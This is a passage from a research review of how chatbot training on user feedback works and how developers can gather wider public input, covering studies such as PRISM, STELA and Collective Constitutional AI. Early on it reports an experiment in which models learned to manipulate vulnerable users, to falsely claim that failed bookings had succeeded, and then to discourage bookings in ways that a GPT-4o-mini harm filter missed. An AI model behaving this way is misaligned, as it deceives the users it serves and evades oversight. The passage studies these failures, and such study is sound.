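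The experiment is strong evidence that this training can produce targeting, but weak evidence about how often it happens in real products. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour. They acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic because it assumes users who take the harmful action enjoy it and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Real vulnerable users would also be less consistent and harder to recognise. Companies normally combine user ratings with other rewards, as Meta and OpenAI did.

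### Attempts to prevent the manipulation

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training data into every round. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

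Those tests were poor at detecting the problem. Even models trained only on feedback from vulnerable users often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared, because a general test is unlikely to contain the clues that trigger the behaviour.

The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, check conversations for harm before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

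In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to discourage people from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognise this as harmful. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini could recognise the final model's behaviour as harmful, but the model had learned it from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

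### Training on different groups' ratings

Researchers can test directly whether it matters who rates by training otherwise identical models on ratings from different groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,095 paid participants from the United States and Germany. The participants rated chatbot responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. All the responses came from one fixed set of 1,761, so the groups were judging the same material.

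The team then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They repeated each comparison with seven base models. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. The team describes these differences as roughly three to five percentage points. The differences don't show that one group's model was better, because GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness may be closer to some groups' views than to others'.

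How the team processed the ratings had a larger effect than the raters' sex. Using every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with an untrained model, while using only the majority's verdict reduced it by 0.158. That gap is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Using only the responses on which all raters agreed reduced toxicity by just 0.039. A five-point scale worked better than a choice between two options, which reduced toxicity by 0.198. A company that collects only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and discards disagreement could lose more information than it would by collecting ratings mostly from one sex.

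The study isolates the effect of rater composition well, because the researchers chose the groups and participants couldn't decide which responses to rate. For the same reason, it can't show how self-selection among a real chatbot's users affects the model. People who rate ChatGPT may differ from other users more in how often they use it or whether they want company than in sex or politics, and those differences could matter more. Ali and colleagues found much disagreement within each group, so demographic labels explain only part of what people prefer.

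In Meta's work on AI characters, the chatbot often answered Hindi speakers in English, and its reward model scored English responses to Hindi prompts above Hindi ones. After the team collected more comparisons to fill this gap in the feedback data and added training examples from failed conversations, such failures fell from 75% to 1.5%. The team made several changes together, so it isn't clear how much the new comparisons contributed. The team could easily identify the group whose judgments were missing.

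Raters' age may also be an important difference. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to 28 models and judge them. They recruited participants from 22 demographic groups and adjusted the results to match census data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best. But the groups ranked many models differently, and the largest differences were between age groups.

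Petrova and colleagues compared finished models and didn't train any. Older Americans are much less likely than younger ones to use ChatGPT, so their preferences are probably scarce in its ratings. A company could measure how much this matters by training one model on ratings from its older users and another on the same number of ratings from younger users, then having people of all ages compare the two.

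## Ways to hear from people whom chat interfaces miss

Researchers and companies can recruit people and ask for their views instead of waiting for users to press a feedback button. The main methods differ in who can take part, whether participants must first talk to a chatbot, what they can comment on, and whether their views are used to train a model.

### Paying people to talk to chatbots

The PRISM project widened the pool of people who rate responses but kept the conversation requirement. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific in late 2023. For Britain and the United States they used samples that roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. They ran 33 separate national studies elsewhere, so that countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate. The task worked as follows:

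1. Participants described their background, their values and how they would like a chatbot to behave.
2. They started six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial.
3. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".
4. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, and participants then explained what was good or missing.

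About 16% of PRISM's participants had never knowingly used a language model, so the study reached some people who would never have seen a rating button. It also reduced nonresponse bias, because participants couldn't rate only the responses they felt strongly about. But the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it was willing to do paid tasks online.

The choice of participants affected which models ranked highest. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants from the United States than it did overall, while a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people disagreed considerably about the top ten. OpenAI's models also did much worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena's votes, but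 this could be due to PRISM's focus on controversial subjects as easily as to its participants.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew small groups of Americans, found each group's highest-rated model, and checked how much the rest of the census-matched sample liked it. Larger groups tended to choose better. The whole sample was less satisfied when 100 men chose than when 100 representative people did. When 100 white participants chose, average satisfaction across the whole sample was if anything higher, but non-white participants were worse off, which a company looking only at the average would have missed.

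Even a perfectly representative group couldn't have found a model that most people preferred, because Americans who chose between the most popular model and three others picked it at most 45% of the time.

### Letting users donate their chats

The ShareLM plugin lets a research team, rather than the company running a model, collect users' feedback. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a Chrome extension that records a volunteer's conversations with ChatGPT and with models on some other websites. The conversations stay on the volunteer's computer for 24 hours, during which the volunteer can rate or delete them. The plugin then uploads the conversations that remain, and the team runs a program to remove identifying details before publishing them.

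Volunteers can also give their age, country and gender. Because the plugin uploads unrated conversations as well as rated ones, outside researchers could use it to compare people who rate with people who don't, without a company's records. This would help them measure nonresponse bias among volunteers, but it would still miss people who don't use chatbots.

The plugin also selects for volunteers who care enough about open research to install it, and it can't record conversations in a phone app. In the terms, the team asks volunteers not to share sensitive or identifying material, so medical and family conversations will probably be scarce. In a test, ten people found the plugin easy to install, but the team acknowledged that it had few users. The wider ShareLM collection contains over 2.3 million conversations, but it includes existing datasets such as WildChat and PRISM, so that total doesn't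 show how many people have donated chats through the plugin.

### Judging conversations without having one

People who have never used a chatbot can still judge a written example. Google DeepMind researchers used this approach in *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) to hear from groups that developers seldom consult. They held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans, meeting separately with female, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants.

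Experts on hate speech first listed ways a chatbot might offend or harm each group. The researchers generated sample conversations on these themes and chose ambiguous ones. Participants rated each conversation alone, discussed it with a moderator for part of a 90-minute session, and rated it again. The researchers turned the participants' comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked whether the rules reflected those comments.

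In one sample, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship. The chatbot first said they would probably qualify, then said they wouldn't because they had worked in industry for five years. A participant worried that such an answer could discourage someone from applying to university at all, a concern that few thumbs-down ratings could convey.

About 21% of the classifications assigned to the rules concerned impartiality, compared with none for the rules that Anthropic published for Claude or Meta published for Llama 2. Those companies put more emphasis on avoiding harm. The researchers devised the categories and chose the conversations, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference in priorities. STELA included about a dozen people from each community, so it can reveal concerns that developers have overlooked, but not how common they are.

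OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used a similar approach on a larger scale. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four prepared responses to each of up to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

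The 80% doesn't mean that people approved four-fifths of the Model Spec. Participants never reviewed the document, OpenAI chose the prompts, and the model that applied the document had already been trained on human preferences. Participants also judged each example separately, so someone could reasonably prefer a more permissive response to an adult's request for erotica without considering how the same rule might affect children.

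### Voting on principles

People can also influence a chatbot without judging any responses. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults which principles a chatbot should follow, then trained a model on the result. Staff at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran the experiment together:

1. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own.
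2. The team removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.
3. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement by its support in both.
4. The team took the highest-scoring statements, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".
5. They trained one model with these principles and another with the principles that Anthropic had published for Claude. They kept the rest of the training the same.

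The score in the third step multiplies the two groups' levels of agreement:

score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

A statement scores 0.81 if 90% of each group agrees with it, but only 0.59 if 99% of one group and 60% of the other agree. The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed just over 85% agreement in each.

This protects a minority only if the software identifies it as an opinion group. If twenty people in a group of 500 all reject a statement, they lower the group's agreement by just four percentage points. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes the related criticism that the process is a kind of majority rule.

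The training method, Constitutional AI, has a model choose between responses according to written principles. The public's principles replaced Anthropic's in teaching one model to avoid harm, but both models learned helpfulness from the same human feedback.

About half the ideas in the two sets of principles overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality, as STELA's participants had, and on making responses accessible to disabled people. The resulting models were similar in most respects:

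| Test | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Stereotypes, across nine social categories | Less biased in all nine | More biased in all nine |
| Similarity to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | Higher for every group |

Drawing the model's principles from a representative sample of the public didn't make its answers more like the public's. Huang and colleagues think this is because people had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to answer political questions, which made its answers less like those of people with opinions.

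The experiment is good evidence that changing the principles changed the model, but weaker evidence that public involvement caused the lower bias, because Anthropic's staff could have written similar principles about impartiality and accessibility. A fairer test would compare several models trained on principles from different random samples of the public with several trained on principles from different teams of developers.

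Participants didn't have to use a chatbot, but Huang and colleagues screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because an earlier pilot without this screen had produced poor data. They assumed the screen would do little harm, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. If the screen excluded everyone who hadn't, it would still leave out up to 42%. PRISM, by contrast, accepted people who knew nothing about chatbots but required them to talk to one.

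A less direct method uses existing surveys. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) derives a large preference dataset from the Integrated Values Survey, which uses nationally representative samples. This could include people who would never join a study about AI. But a developer has to infer how someone's answer about, say, religion or family should affect a chatbot's response, and that person might disagree with the inference.

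### What reached a trained model

| Project | Who took part | Had to converse first | What they judged | Effect on a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | English-speaking Prolific workers | Yes | Responses to their own prompts | None tested; the data are public |
| ShareLM | Users who install a plugin | Yes | Their own chats | None tested; the data are public |
| STELA | Members of four American groups | No | Sample conversations | None tested |
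| OpenAI's consultation | English readers in 19 countries | No | Prepared responses | Possible, through the Model Spec |
| Collective Constitutional AI | US adults familiar with generative AI | No | Principles | Measured in a research model |

OpenAI adopted some of the changes that emerged from its consultation, deferred others and rejected the rest. Its staff made these decisions after considering safety policy, product plans and technical limits, and they didn't check the final wording with participants. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation, so the changes could influence later models. But the announcement of the results included no comparison of a model before and after the changes.

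In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (January 2026) published criteria that the same participants had written or rated for individual prompts, and scored responses against them. When 297 new people from 31 countries compared pairs of responses, they preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A developer could therefore use the criteria to check a model against the participants' wishes, though not very precisely.

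Putting a rule in a document also doesn't guarantee that a model will behave as intended. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their model followed the public's principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how well such models follow individual principles. In Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's think tank, acknowledges that Claude doesn't always follow its constitution.

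### Commenting on what chatbots are for

Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that recruiting a more diverse group of people to give the same kind of feedback "misses the core issue". For example, a hospital could ask a perfectly representative group of patients to rate how a chatbot explains test results. The explanations might become clearer and kinder, but better sampling can't give patients a say in whether they hear their results from a chatbot if the hospital decided that before choosing the sample.

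Cooper and Zafiroglu extend their criticism to consultations such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Non-users can take part in these, but they are mostly about what a model says, after the company has decided what to build. Cooper and Zafiroglu also object that most of the consultations aim for agreement, when disagreement and refusal are normal in a democracy, and that a company may have a commercial interest in announcing a consensus. They consider STELA an exception.

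Collective Constitutional AI gives their argument some support. The team removed the statement that an AI should report illegal activity, because changing the principles couldn't give the model that ability. This was sensible for a training experiment, but the public might want to discuss whether a chatbot should report crimes.

The line between responses and purposes is less clear than Cooper and Zafiroglu suggest. STELA's participants began with individual responses and went on to question whether a chatbot was qualified to give career or financial advice at all. Unlike a thumbs-down, a discussion can move from responses to purposes if the moderator lets it and someone records the result.

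Cooper and Zafiroglu propose lasting arrangements in which affected groups and institutions help set the agenda. They suggest starting with workshops in fields such as education, healthcare and journalism, which could develop into permanent organisations with shared technical resources, rules and ways of making decisions. Members of a teachers' union, for example, could discuss whether chatbots should write homework, put their position to developers and ask a year later what had changed. Cooper and Zafiroglu haven't tested the proposal, and they acknowledge that it would be hard to fund over many years, to keep relevant to local needs as it grows, and to turn discussions into something developers can use.

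Some existing efforts offer a partial solution. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, in June 2023, 1,000 Americans proposed and ranked priorities for making AI safe. This subject is broader than feedback on individual model responses. OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the results, though not necessarily to act on them.

Anthropic has consulted scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups about what good character means for AI. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports that one discussion led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Misaligned behaviour became markedly less common on several tests, though pausing might have helped as much as the reminder. These conversations show that outsiders can suggest changes that ratings would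 not have produced. But the company invited people for their expertise, so they are not a representative sample of the public.

The company usually keeps the final decision, whoever takes part. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, point out that staff write most AI constitutions, with some outside consultation, and that these documents don't come from a democratic process. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council to meet the demand for democratic involvement. The council would need some power over a company's decisions to be more than another consultation.

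### Cost, speed and disagreement

Consulting people costs more per person than collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. PRISM's participants earned about £10.50 each for a typical 70-minute session, or roughly £16,000 for all 1,500. STELA paid each of its 44 participants $150, a total of $6,600. These figures leave out researchers, experts, moderators and software, which probably cost much more. But even several times these amounts would be small compared with the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller contract with a data vendor. Cost is a stronger objection to a permanent organisation in every field and country than to an occasional study.

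Speed is a bigger problem. STELA's discussions ended in March 2023 and its results appeared a year later, whereas OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. A panel that meets a few times a year can't replace rapid feedback on a faulty release. Delay does little harm when the question is whether schools should use chatbots, because the answer won't change with every new model.

People who don't use chatbots may also misunderstand what chatbots can do. The poor data in the Collective Constitutional AI pilot suggest that this is a problem. Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching and discussion time in communities with little experience of AI. How much people need to know depends on the question. A patient needs no technical training to say whether they want a doctor present when they receive bad news, but might need help to judge whether a chatbot's summary of the diagnosis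 is accurate.

Recruiting people outside the chat interface introduces new forms of self-selection that are hard to avoid. Members of a sample matched to the census by age and gender may still differ from the population in their willingness to fill in online surveys or their familiarity with chatbots. A permanent council would favour people who have free evenings and are confident in meetings. Choosing members at random and paying for childcare and lost wages would help, but some people invited would still decline. Representatives of unions or charities may speak mainly for their most active members.

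Hearing from more groups will reveal more conflicts between them. In Collective Constitutional AI, most statements attracted clear majorities, perhaps because it is easy to agree that a chatbot should be fair. Disagreements appear when people apply such principles to particular cases. For a CoVal prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some criteria called for relevant Islamic context and others for no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. A shorter version of the dataset, which kept only popular and compatible criteria, contained neither kind. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants, and they also published the full set.

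OpenAI suggests that it might eventually offer several default behaviours for people with different values. That could let users choose how much religious context they want without imposing their choice on others. Multiple defaults wouldn't settle whether a school should use a chatbot to mark essays, because that decision would apply to every pupil in the class.
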